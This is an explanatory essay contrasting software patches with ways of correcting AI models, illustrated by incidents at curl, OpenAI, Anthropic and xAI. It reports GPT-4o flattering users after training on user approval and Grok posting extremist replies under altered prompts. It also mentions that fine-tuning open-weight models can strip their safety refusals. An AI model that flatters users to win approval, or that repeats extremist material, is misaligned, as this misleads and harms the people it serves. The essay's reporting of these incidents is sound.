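# Public Beliefs About Fixing AI and the Rules for Patching and Recalling Models

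## How does changing an AI model differ from changing a program?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on artificial intelligence (AI) models. A model is a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted by processing huge quantities of text, until the model can continue a text in a useful way. Models sometimes give false, dangerous or irritating answers, so users complain and developers try to change the model. Lawmakers and regulators now ask developers to fix, withdraw or recall models that cause harm. The term "recall" is borrowed from product safety law, and "patch" from software security.

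These words reflect a mental model, a person's working picture of how something functions, used to predict what it will do and what would repair it. Many people picture an AI model as a program with a faulty line that an engineer can find and correct. Others picture a database with a wrong entry. Whether a duty to fix an AI model makes sense depends a good deal on how accurate these pictures are, and comparing two real repairs, one to a program and one to a chatbot, is a good place to start.

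### A bug in an ordinary program

curl is a small program, with an accompanying library, that a great deal of other software uses to fetch data over the internet. On 3 March 2026 a user reported that it could leak a bearer token, a string of characters that gives whoever holds it access to an account. The leak involved redirects, in which a server answers a request by pointing to another address. As curl's advisory *token leak with redirect and netrc* (2026) explains, if the user kept a file of saved logins with an entry covering the second address, curl sent the first server's token to the second server as well.

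According to the copy of the bug report in Vulners' *curl*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, the person who reported the bug had traced it to line 822 of a file named http.c, where the code skipped the check on whether a server should receive the token. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, wrote the fix three days later. Until then, curl had sent the token whenever the connection was not to a proxy (an intermediary server), a token existed, and the user had not supplied an authorisation header by hand. Stenberg (2026), in *File curl-CVE-2026-3783.patch of Package curl.43131*, added one line with a fourth condition, a call to the function that does the missing check. He also wrote a test in which a simulated server redirects curl to a second address. The test passes only if curl sends the second request without the token.

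The corrected version came out on 11 March. The line it added was a patch, a change to code that removes a known fault. Users could install the corrected version, or add the line to an older version and rebuild the program. The Linux distribution openSUSE prepared the patch for a version several releases old. As a last resort, the advisory listed avoiding the use of bearer tokens with redirects. On its own, this was a mitigation, a measure that makes a harm rarer or smaller without removing its cause.

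An earlier fix, from December 2025, was incomplete and left this leak open, according to the bug report in Vulners. Stenberg describes a worse case in *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023). A function that curl runs several times during one connection lost a setting between runs, so curl could copy an over-long address into a stretch of memory too small to hold it. The flaw stayed in the code for 1,315 days, although the project repeatedly ran automated analysers over it. After somebody found it, however, Stenberg wrote that "reading the code now it is impossible not to see the bug," and he could quote the faulty lines and trace every step from them to the failure.

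### How training produces a model

Nobody can read a language model in that way, because nobody wrote it. In conventional programming, as Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, put it, people write the rules that turn inputs into outputs. In machine learning people write a learning procedure, and the procedure generates the rules from data. Their simplest example is a lender that predicts repayment from a customer's age, gender and credit score. Such a model might take the form

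probability of repayment = a + b₁ × age + b₂ × gender + b₃ × credit score

and training consists of finding the four numbers a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ that best fit the record of past loans. No programmer chose these numbers, but anyone can see what each one does, and a lender that wants to stop using gender can set b₂ to zero. Large language models have billions or even trillions of such numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. At that size, Hadfield and Clark write, intervening to modify a model's behaviour "can be very difficult".

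A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the computer takes real text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually followed. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token: with natural logarithms, about 2.3 if p was 0.1 and about 0.7 if p was 0.5. The computer then works out how the penalty would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves all the weights a small step in whichever direction lowers it:

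new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the penalty

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training that uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on examples of good answers and with rewards for answers that score well. This changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so fine-tuning updates "do not add a detachable filter to a neutral core", as Lin (2026) writes in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. A correction made by further training can therefore also change behavior unrelated to the problem it was meant to fix.

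### An unwanted habit with no faulty line

In November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. Staff at the company looked for verbal tics and found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of how they traced the habit.

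Mentions of the creatures became more common in a later model, GPT-5.4, and this time a clear pattern emerged. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Each personality includes a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The Nerdy prompt included an instruction to use playful language, but OpenAI found that this only partly explained the frequent mentions.

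The rest came from training. OpenAI's staff compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked. Trainers had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Later fine-tuning examples then included some of the model's own goblin-filled answers, which strengthened the habit.

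OpenAI traced the habit to a fairly specific cause in the training process, but correcting that process does not change a model that has already been trained. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, and it had an even stronger tendency to mention goblins than GPT-5.4. For Codex, its coding application, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction, which suppressed the habit without changing the model's weights. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the question. OpenAI says it added the line "to mitigate" the habit, and for users who liked the goblins it published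 a command that starts Codex without the line.

If curl's developers had made a discovery equivalent to OpenAI's, they could have fixed the problem by correcting the source code, rebuilding the program and releasing it. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training procedure, and rebuilding from those means training again. Developers can also fine-tune the existing model further or try model editing, a calculated change to selected weights meant to alter one fact or behaviour. Both methods adjust the model's weights, which are numbers whose individual meanings nobody specified.

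The complaint was also different. curl should never send the token to the wrong server, so one test can show whether it does. But a goblin is acceptable in a fairy tale, and OpenAI found that most of its models' uses of "frog" were legitimate. Users disliked how often the models mentioned such creatures and in what contexts, and no single answer can confirm or rule out that problem.

### The layers of a deployed product

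The Codex instruction worked at all because the product people use includes more than a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. In Lin's working model of such a system, the product first combines the system prompt, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and any tool results into a single text called the context. An input filter may check this text. The weights, which stay fixed during use, turn the context into probabilities for the next token, and a decoding setting determines how the product picks a token from them. An output filter may then block or alter the answer before it reaches the user. If the output is a request to use a tool, such as a database search, the product adds the result to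 the context and the cycle starts again.

| Layer | What it does | Where it comes from | What a change involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the context into probabilities for the next token | Training sets them | More training, or a calculated edit |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | People write it | Rewriting text |
| Decoding settings | Fix how the product picks a token | People choose them | Altering a few numbers |
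| Retrieved documents | Supply facts for the answer at hand | Mostly people write them | Replacing or deleting a document |
| Filters | Block or alter inputs and outputs | People write some; others are trained models | Editing rules, or retraining the filter |
| Tools | Search, calculate, run code, act on other systems | People write them as ordinary software | Patching code |

The popular pictures are right for several of these layers. If a company's chatbot quotes an old refund policy because that policy is still in its document store, the entry is wrong and somebody can replace it. A tool that crashes has an ordinary software bug. The system prompt is an intermediate case. People write it and can change it in a minute, but its effect depends on the model's weights, and the model may follow it imperfectly.

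Filters can also combine written rules with training. The models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* are trained to sort content according to a plain-text policy that the user writes. Lin's main example of such layering is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. In DeepSeek's own app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The weights also produce refusals and party-line answers, so removing the filters would remove only part of the censorship. Lin adds that when a model's weights are secret, outsiders cannot tell which layer is responsible for what they see.

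Often no single company controls all the layers. A retailer may write the prompt and maintain the documents for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another firm's model. The retailer can correct both within the hour but has no access to the model's weights.

Changes to ordinary code can go badly wrong too. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects a large share of web traffic, were adjusting a filter to shield customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the adjustment, so they switched the tool off. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that switching it off exposed an error that had gone unnoticed in the code for years, and websites accounting for about 28 percent of the traffic the company serves began to return error pages. Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks something that worked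 before. The error message included the file and line number, and the engineers ended the outage after about 25 minutes by undoing the change.

That last step was a rollback, the return to an earlier version. A developer can also roll back a model if it has kept the old weights, and it doesn't need to understand what went wrong to do so. Any faults in the earlier model will also return.

### Hosted and open-weight models

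How far a change reaches depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers its provider controls, and users access it over the internet. When the provider changes the prompt, adds a filter or replaces the weights, users get the new version automatically. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, copy and change.

OpenAI has released both hosted and open-weight models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, states that once the weights are released, determined attackers could fine-tune them to get past the models' safety refusals, and OpenAI would have no way to add mitigations or revoke access. OpenAI would also have trouble noticing, because the models run on equipment the user controls. According to its help pages, the company does not receive the data people send to these models unless they choose to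 share it or use one of its hosting partners.

Installed software has a similar problem. The curl project cannot update the copies on other people's computers, and its advisory warns that many applications include the library without advertising it. But most people who run curl want the leak fixed and will install the new version if they hear of it, whereas someone who wants an open-weight model to do what its developer trained it to refuse has good reason to keep the old copy.

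In product safety, withdrawal means stopping further supply, while recall means getting back, repairing or disabling what users already have. Withdrawing a hosted model is nearly the same as recalling it, because users have no copy and lose the model when the provider switches it off. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it by taking down the download page, but a recall would need the cooperation of everyone who has kept a copy.

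## What do the public and policymakers believe about fixing AI?

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a question. Forty-five percent thought it was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28 percent chose the answer closest to the process described above, that the system uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next. Another 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought a person in the background writes each reply. These figures come from *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an independent analysis of the two organisations' public dataset. The pollsters weighted the sample to represent the adult population and gave a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points.

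Inexperience alone doesn't seem to explain the wrong answers, because regular chatbot users did no better: 27 percent of them chose word prediction and 44 percent the database. About 30 percent of all respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42 percent had never tried one. If regular users are that 30 percent, their margin of error is about 3.2 / √0.3, or nearly six points, and the survey shows no difference between them and everybody else.

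Respondents also answered a question about how AI systems learn to write. Thirty-nine percent correctly said that the systems process huge amounts of text, 33 percent thought that programmers wrote rules for writing, and 23 percent thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Older respondents leaned towards the answer about programmers' rules, and the youngest adults were the most likely to answer correctly.

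Some of the 72 percent who missed the word-prediction answer are less mistaken than others. Somebody who has watched ChatGPT search the web has some reason to say that it looks things up. Lin (see the previous section) also counts "just next-token prediction" as a misconception when people treat it as a complete explanation, because it leaves out later training, retrieved documents and tools. The word "exact" is harder to defend, since even a chatbot that has retrieved the right page writes its answer token by token.

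The survey did not ask about repair, but it seems reasonable to infer that a person who imagines a database will also imagine somebody correcting the entry.

### Metaphors and folk theories

Multiple-choice questions also limit people to the descriptions of AI that a pollster thought of. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) instead asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited about 1,000 people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. After removing answers that seemed to come from ChatGPT, they sorted most of the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups.

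Tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives made up 10 percent, as did brains. Search engines (9 percent) and libraries or encyclopedias (5 percent) are both close to the database picture. Computers made up 7 percent, children 4 percent and animals 2 percent. One participant compared AI to teaching a dog tricks by rewarding it, which fairly describes the reward training that led ChatGPT to mention goblins.

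To measure how human-like the metaphors were, Cheng and colleagues used a language model that estimates which pronoun would fit in place of "AI":

score = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

"AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". The share of metaphors scoring above zero rose by 34 percent over the period. Teachers, friends, assistants and children became more common, while computers and search engines became less common. If people's ideas about repair follow their metaphors, some people moved from seeing repair as correcting entries towards seeing it as teaching. However, the researchers had told participants that accuracy did not matter, so a metaphor may show only what came to mind first. The most recent answers are also more than two years old.

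Smaller studies suggest where people's ideas about AI come from. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, found in focus groups that people build their theories of chatbots by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from using chatbots, and comparing them with familiar objects. These theories then guide how people deal with the chatbot.

One such theory, which Lin describes, is that a chatbot is a kind of growing diary that learns from each conversation. A user who believes this may point out a mistake, get an apology and a better answer, and conclude that the mistake is now fixed. But the model's weights have not changed, so the correction works only while it remains in the context, or if the product stores it in a separate memory and adds it to later prompts. It does nothing for other users. Lin also rejects the opposite belief, that chatbots remember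 nothing, because many products keep such a memory.

People also hold several views of AI at once. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, describes participants who knew that a chatbot was a statistical system but still explained what it did as they would explain a person's actions. Their explanations affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves, and so presumably whom they would expect to fix the problem.

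The failures people notice may also affect what they believe about fixing AI. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, such as asking it for recipes when cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. The 24 scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure, and eight specialists checked which kind each one illustrated. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in an answer, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, for instance in how developers collect and use data. People who see only a bad answer have little reason to ask whether training caused it, and may accept blocking that answer as a complete fix.

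### Safety training as a removable filter

Five of Lin's six misconceptions are about what models are: autocomplete, an average of the internet, a store of copied text, a diary (or a machine without any memory), and either a human-like mind or a device that understands nothing. The other is about how developers control them. Lin writes that many people imagine a neutral model with a thin, removable layer of safety training on top that adds refusals and politeness.

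Lin rejects two conclusions that make this idea attractive to anyone thinking about repair: that a developer can tighten the layer after an incident without affecting anything else, and that a user who removes it will find an honest, uncensored model underneath. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, so it can also change the model's style, the subjects it covers and how often it refuses. The model underneath already has the habits and omissions of its pre-training data, so it isn't neutral. Lin suggests comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, with any external filters held constant, to see what else has changed.

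The belief has some basis, since operators can remove a product's external filters without retraining. Even changes to the weights are sometimes easier to undo than Lin's general argument suggests. After DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, independent groups fine-tuned it on factual answers to questions it had refused. The resulting versions refused less and could still reason. Other groups edited or removed the weights most closely associated with censorship and reported little loss in benchmark scores. Lin therefore calls the censorship "partly editable".

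No one knows how common the filter belief is. Lin's article is a conceptual analysis that draws on other people's studies, and it gives no figure for the share of the public or of officials who hold any of the six misconceptions.

### Beliefs that are sound for software

Some programmers think the public is confused about AI because people apply what they have correctly learned about software, namely that it contains bugs, that bugs can do great damage and that engineers can fix them. They think this leads experts and everybody else to talk past each other. A version of the argument that circulated in 2025 listed five beliefs as true of software but false of AI models. Other programmers disputed most of the list, often because they thought the beliefs were not true of software either.

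The first belief on the list is that faults come from mistakes in the code. The argument against it is that a model's faults usually come from its training data, which is too large for anyone to check. FineWeb, a public dataset, contains about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Critics replied that sound code can also fail because of a bad installation or a weakness in the system it runs on, and that a well-trained model can still give a wrong answer because the product picks its tokens partly at random. Both replies are correct, but engineers still have no faulty line to look for in the weights.

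Another belief is that careful reading will find the bug. Critics pointed out that when a program does several things at once, its faults can depend on timing and any reader can miss them. The older curl flaw supports the critics, although it was obvious in the code once someone had found it. The argument goes too far in the other direction when it treats the causes of a model's behaviour as practically untraceable. OpenAI traced its goblins to a reward, though not by reading the weights.

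Programmers were especially scornful of the idea that a fixed bug stays fixed, since regressions are routine in their work. But they can rerun a test for the exact failure, such as Stenberg's, on every later version. A developer who has retrained a model can show that it now behaves well on the prompts someone tried, but a differently worded prompt may still produce the old behaviour.

The belief that the same input always gives the same output is the weakest item on the list. A model with fixed weights can in principle do this, and much of the variation users see comes from decoding settings that people chose. Ordinary software that runs across many machines can also be unpredictable. Language models do differ from ordinary software in how much their answers can change when the user adds a question mark or rephrases a sentence.

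Finally, people expect engineers to be able to meet a specification they are given in advance. Large software projects can fall short of this, but a programmer can at least write curl's rule about tokens in code and test it. A rule like "never help anyone commit a crime" covers an unlimited number of conversations, and developers have no procedure for guaranteeing that a model will follow it.

The argument is more often right about models than about software. It also assumes the public believes that programmers wrote the rules, which the Searchlight data support only partly. A third of respondents believed this, but more of them pictured a database. One reader of the argument objected that most people have almost no idea how computing works and take reassurance from a vague but strong intuition that humans will always be in charge. Surveys about control have come closer to measuring that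 intuition, although they mostly record what people want.

### What people want and what they believe

According to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026), 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans in a survey of likely voters wanted AI to have a guaranteed off switch. Almost as many wanted companies to wait to build AI until they could control it, and 72 percent of each party supported mandatory safety tests before release. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

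Support for a guaranteed off switch is an attitude, and people who give a pollster the same answer can hold opposite beliefs about whether engineers can build one that works. One voter may demand a switch because she assumes that engineers can easily install one, and another because he fears that none will work.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) asked about belief more directly. Participants said how far they agreed that, once AI systems are advanced enough, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off", and how far they thought testing can prevent harmful use. The researchers combined the answers on each topic into a single score because they wanted to see whether reading about AI changes people's views.

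In one study, 815 American participants answered questions before and after reading several pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no immediate effect on participants' views. A further group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views shifted substantially.

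In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed participants short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then asked how far the models possess 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. Among 470 participants, those who saw the companion video credited the models with more of these capacities than the other groups did. A second experiment, with 604 people, had the same result. The machine video did not lower such beliefs, but it made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

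Together, the experiments suggest that what people are told about AI affects how they think about it much more than the choice of words does. Replacing "the model learned" with "the developers trained the model" in a public notice would probably not, on its own, change what readers think a repair involves. Explaining how developers retrain a model might, but neither team tested this.

The researchers who ran these surveys and experiments didn't ask people whether a developer can fix a fault in a model, how long that would take or whether the fault might come back. Researchers could describe a failure, offer several remedies and ask participants to predict what each would achieve. Until somebody does this, the only evidence about people's beliefs about repair is their beliefs about how AI works and attitudes that are compatible with almost any belief about repair.

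### What officials know

There is less evidence on policymakers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, towns and townships. The first surveyed 524 officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the second surveyed 504 in 2023, after it. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. Across the two surveys, 52 percent of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent felt adequately informed.

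Among these officials, support for rules was much more common than confidence in their own knowledge of AI. That can be reasonable, since an official can want food inspected without knowing any microbiology. One item is more relevant to repair: 72 percent favoured regulation that "ensures deployed AI systems are safe, robust, and fair". The wording specifies a result but leaves open whether developers know how to achieve it. The survey asked officials to rate their own knowledge and did not test it. They were also local politicians, most of whom did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and their answers are weak evidence of what members of national parliaments or the staff of regulators believe.

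*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared published policy documents with two 2019 surveys of AI researchers. The researchers preferred definitions based on what a system technically does, while the policy documents tended to define AI by its likeness to human thought or behaviour. Krafft and colleagues worried that human-like definitions fit imagined future machines better than systems already in use. They cite earlier research in which city employees did not count automated licence plate readers as AI. A human-like definition fits better with seeing AI as a person who can be trained than as faulty code, but it shows how the drafters classified technologies and is only weak evidence of how they would fix one.

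Lin's examples are more recent and come from academic publishers' rules. The publisher SAGE warns that a model could reproduce significant chunks of existing text without citing the source. This does happen, but Lin argues that emphasizing it encourages readers to think of a model as a lookup table and overlook the more common problem of uncredited paraphrase. The removable filter, the misconception most relevant to repair, does not appear in the policies Lin examined, which contain little about fine-tuning. These policies govern authors and reviewers, so their drafters did not need to consider how a developer would correct a model.

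Legislative hearings would be a better place to look for lawmakers' beliefs, because lawmakers there ask developers what they can change and how quickly. Their questions can still be ambiguous, since a senator who asks why a company doesn't just fix its chatbot may believe the company can, or may want its chief executive to admit in public that it can't.

### Five pictures and the remedies they suggest

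The evidence so far points to several competing pictures of AI, each with its own idea of what a repair looks like.

| Picture | What a fault is | Remedy it suggests | Where the picture works | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A wrong line | Find the line and patch it | Tools and written filter rules | The weights contain no such line |
| Database | A wrong entry | Correct or delete the entry | Retrieved documents | The weights have no labelled entries |
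| Manufactured product | A defect in design or production | Stop supply; repair, replace or take back | A hosted model, which its provider can replace | Users keep their copies of open-weight models |
| Trainable person | Ignorance or a bad habit | Explain, reward, retrain | Fine-tuning | Telling a chatbot about its mistake leaves the weights unchanged |
| Machine with a switch | Dangerous operation | Turn it off | A hosted model | Copies elsewhere keep running, and the fault remains |

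Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. People who think of the chatbot as a database will expect the company to correct the dose by the next morning, and will suspect negligence if the error reappears in different wording. People who think of it as a trainee will expect gradual improvement and perhaps forgive a few lapses. People who think of it as a product may want the company to withdraw the model until a better one is ready, even if it answers millions of other questions well.

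The database and code pictures have the clearest support in survey data, and the metaphor study suggests that the picture of AI as a person was becoming more common. Evidence for the product picture is weakest. The tools in Cheng and colleagues' study included engines and appliances, which are manufactured goods, but nobody asked participants what they would do with a defective one. This evidence does not show whether any of these pictures influenced legislation.

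Picturing AI as a person also affects who has to provide the remedy. Hou and colleagues described a restaurant whose chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours, and let participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself by responsibility. Lin recounts a real case of this kind, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The duty to provide a remedy therefore stayed with the airline, which was able to do so.

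The economist Sendhil Mullainathan made a more optimistic comparison between people and machines in *The New York Times* in December 2019, arguing that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He drew on two of his own studies. In one, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers thousands of invented résumés and found that applicants with typically white names received more calls than equally qualified applicants with typically Black names. The experiment was laborious, and it did not provide a way to change the employers' minds. In the other, he and his colleagues examined an algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. It predicted what patients would cost, and because less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, it underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers could find the bias by analysing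 records, and could reduce it by having the algorithm predict health as well as cost.

That repair worked because the fault lay in a choice people had made and could identify, namely what the algorithm should predict. Changing the target and retraining is manageable for a model that produces a single score. A chatbot's bias may take different forms in job references, medical advice and jokes, and no single target accounts for all of it. Mullainathan's comparison still partly applies to chatbots, because researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times with only a name changed, and a provider can deliver an improvement to every user of a hosted model at once. Neither is possible with employers. But he claimed only that algorithms are easier to correct than people. That is a low standard, and a chatbot could meet it even if nobody could correct it completely or on demand.

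## What can developers change without retraining a model?

When a hosted chatbot starts behaving badly, its provider can respond without retraining the model. Staff can edit the system prompt, add or tighten a filter, switch off a feature or tool, or go back to an earlier version. These changes can reach every user within hours or days, while retraining usually takes longer.

### Editing the system prompt

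A prompt edit is the quickest of the four and takes effect in the next conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls system prompts easy to modify but says they have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than further training.

An edit can also do damage that its writer didn't foresee. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing its coding application, Claude Code, for a new model that tended to write at length. Staff added a line to the prompt limiting final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between tool uses to 25 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line passed several weeks of internal tests and went out on 16 April. Engineers investigating complaints about the product then removed lines from the prompt and used a wider set of tests to measure the effect of each. One test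 showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and Anthropic took the line out on 20 April.

Two other changes also made Claude Code worse that spring. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default for how much the model reasons before answering, and it restored the old setting on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug in the ordinary code repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Each change affected different users at different times, so Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Engineers took weeks to find the changes, which were then simple to undo.

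### OpenAI's flattering update

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the main models behind ChatGPT, every few months with further training. The April update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched the early reactions for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers were trying to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

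The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably made the flattery worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

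Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. In a small trial with real users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts who talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery. Staff had discussed flattery as a risk for some time, but no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test and trial results, and later called this "the wrong call".

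Like the new reward, the trial relied partly on users' approval, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would tend to do well in it.

OpenAI investigated the causes after the rollback, and even then said only that each change "may have played a part". Because it acted without a diagnosis, OpenAI had to give up the whole update, including any improvements from the work on memory and newer data.

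### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. Its first prompt incident, smaller than a later one, came in February 2025, when users noticed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer said that a new employee had made the change and that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out.

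At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed its review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or publish the altered text. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that the problem was over within a few hours.

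On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced this to an instruction from the previous weekend telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction the same day.

xAI later gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code had brought a set of outdated instructions back into use, and they stayed active for 16 hours. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that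 these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other instructions and values, and to repeat extremist views that were already in a thread.

xAI's staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to identify the lines, meaning they removed parts of the instructions and compared the results, much as Anthropic's engineers did with Claude Code. Reading a system prompt may not reveal which sentence will cause trouble, since a request to keep replies engaging looks harmless. Faults in a system prompt can therefore be harder to trace than they were in curl, even though the prompt is written in plain English.

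xAI didn't rely on the prompt alone. It deleted posts and, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported, began to block hate speech before Grok could post it. That evening it paused Grok's public replies. It then removed the old instructions and said it had "refactored the entire system". Publishing the prompts, the safeguard xAI had promised in May, had not exposed the problem: the programmer Simon Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the published history, which the company updated by hand.

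A new model, Grok 4, came out the day after the incident and soon had two problems. Removing the old instructions had ended the July incident on X, but jokes about MechaHitler were still on the web. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes and sometimes gave that as its name. When they asked for its opinion on a subject, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. This time xAI identified no recent instruction to remove, so it added new ones. Willison (2025) quotes these instructions, which told Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and to distrust what other people's pages said about its identity. xAI later added "even when asked" to the second instruction. The company described these edits as a way "to mitigate" the problems.

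### Why these repairs look easy

Someone who followed these stories in the news could reasonably conclude that engineers fix a chatbot much as they fix a program. Grok's account on X told users "we fixed a bug". Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". On 8 July xAI said it could "quickly identify and update the model". NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, however, quotes a later statement in which xAI attributed the episode to a cause "independent of the underlying language model".

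The comparison with software is fair but limited. In both incidents, a recent change had caused the trouble, and the company could restore what had been in place before. Cloudflare's engineers ended their outage the same way. The Grok case was especially similar to a software fault because the cause was text that somebody had written. But undoing a change doesn't fix a fault that the earlier version also had.

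Flattery was partly a fault of this kind. In August 2025 OpenAI compared the latest GPT-4o with GPT-5's standard model, which it had trained specifically to flatter less. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new model 0.052. In early trials with real users, the new model gave flattering answers 69 percent less often to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users. OpenAI did not include the withdrawn April version in the comparison, so these figures don't measure how much flattery the rollback had removed, though a good deal evidently remained.

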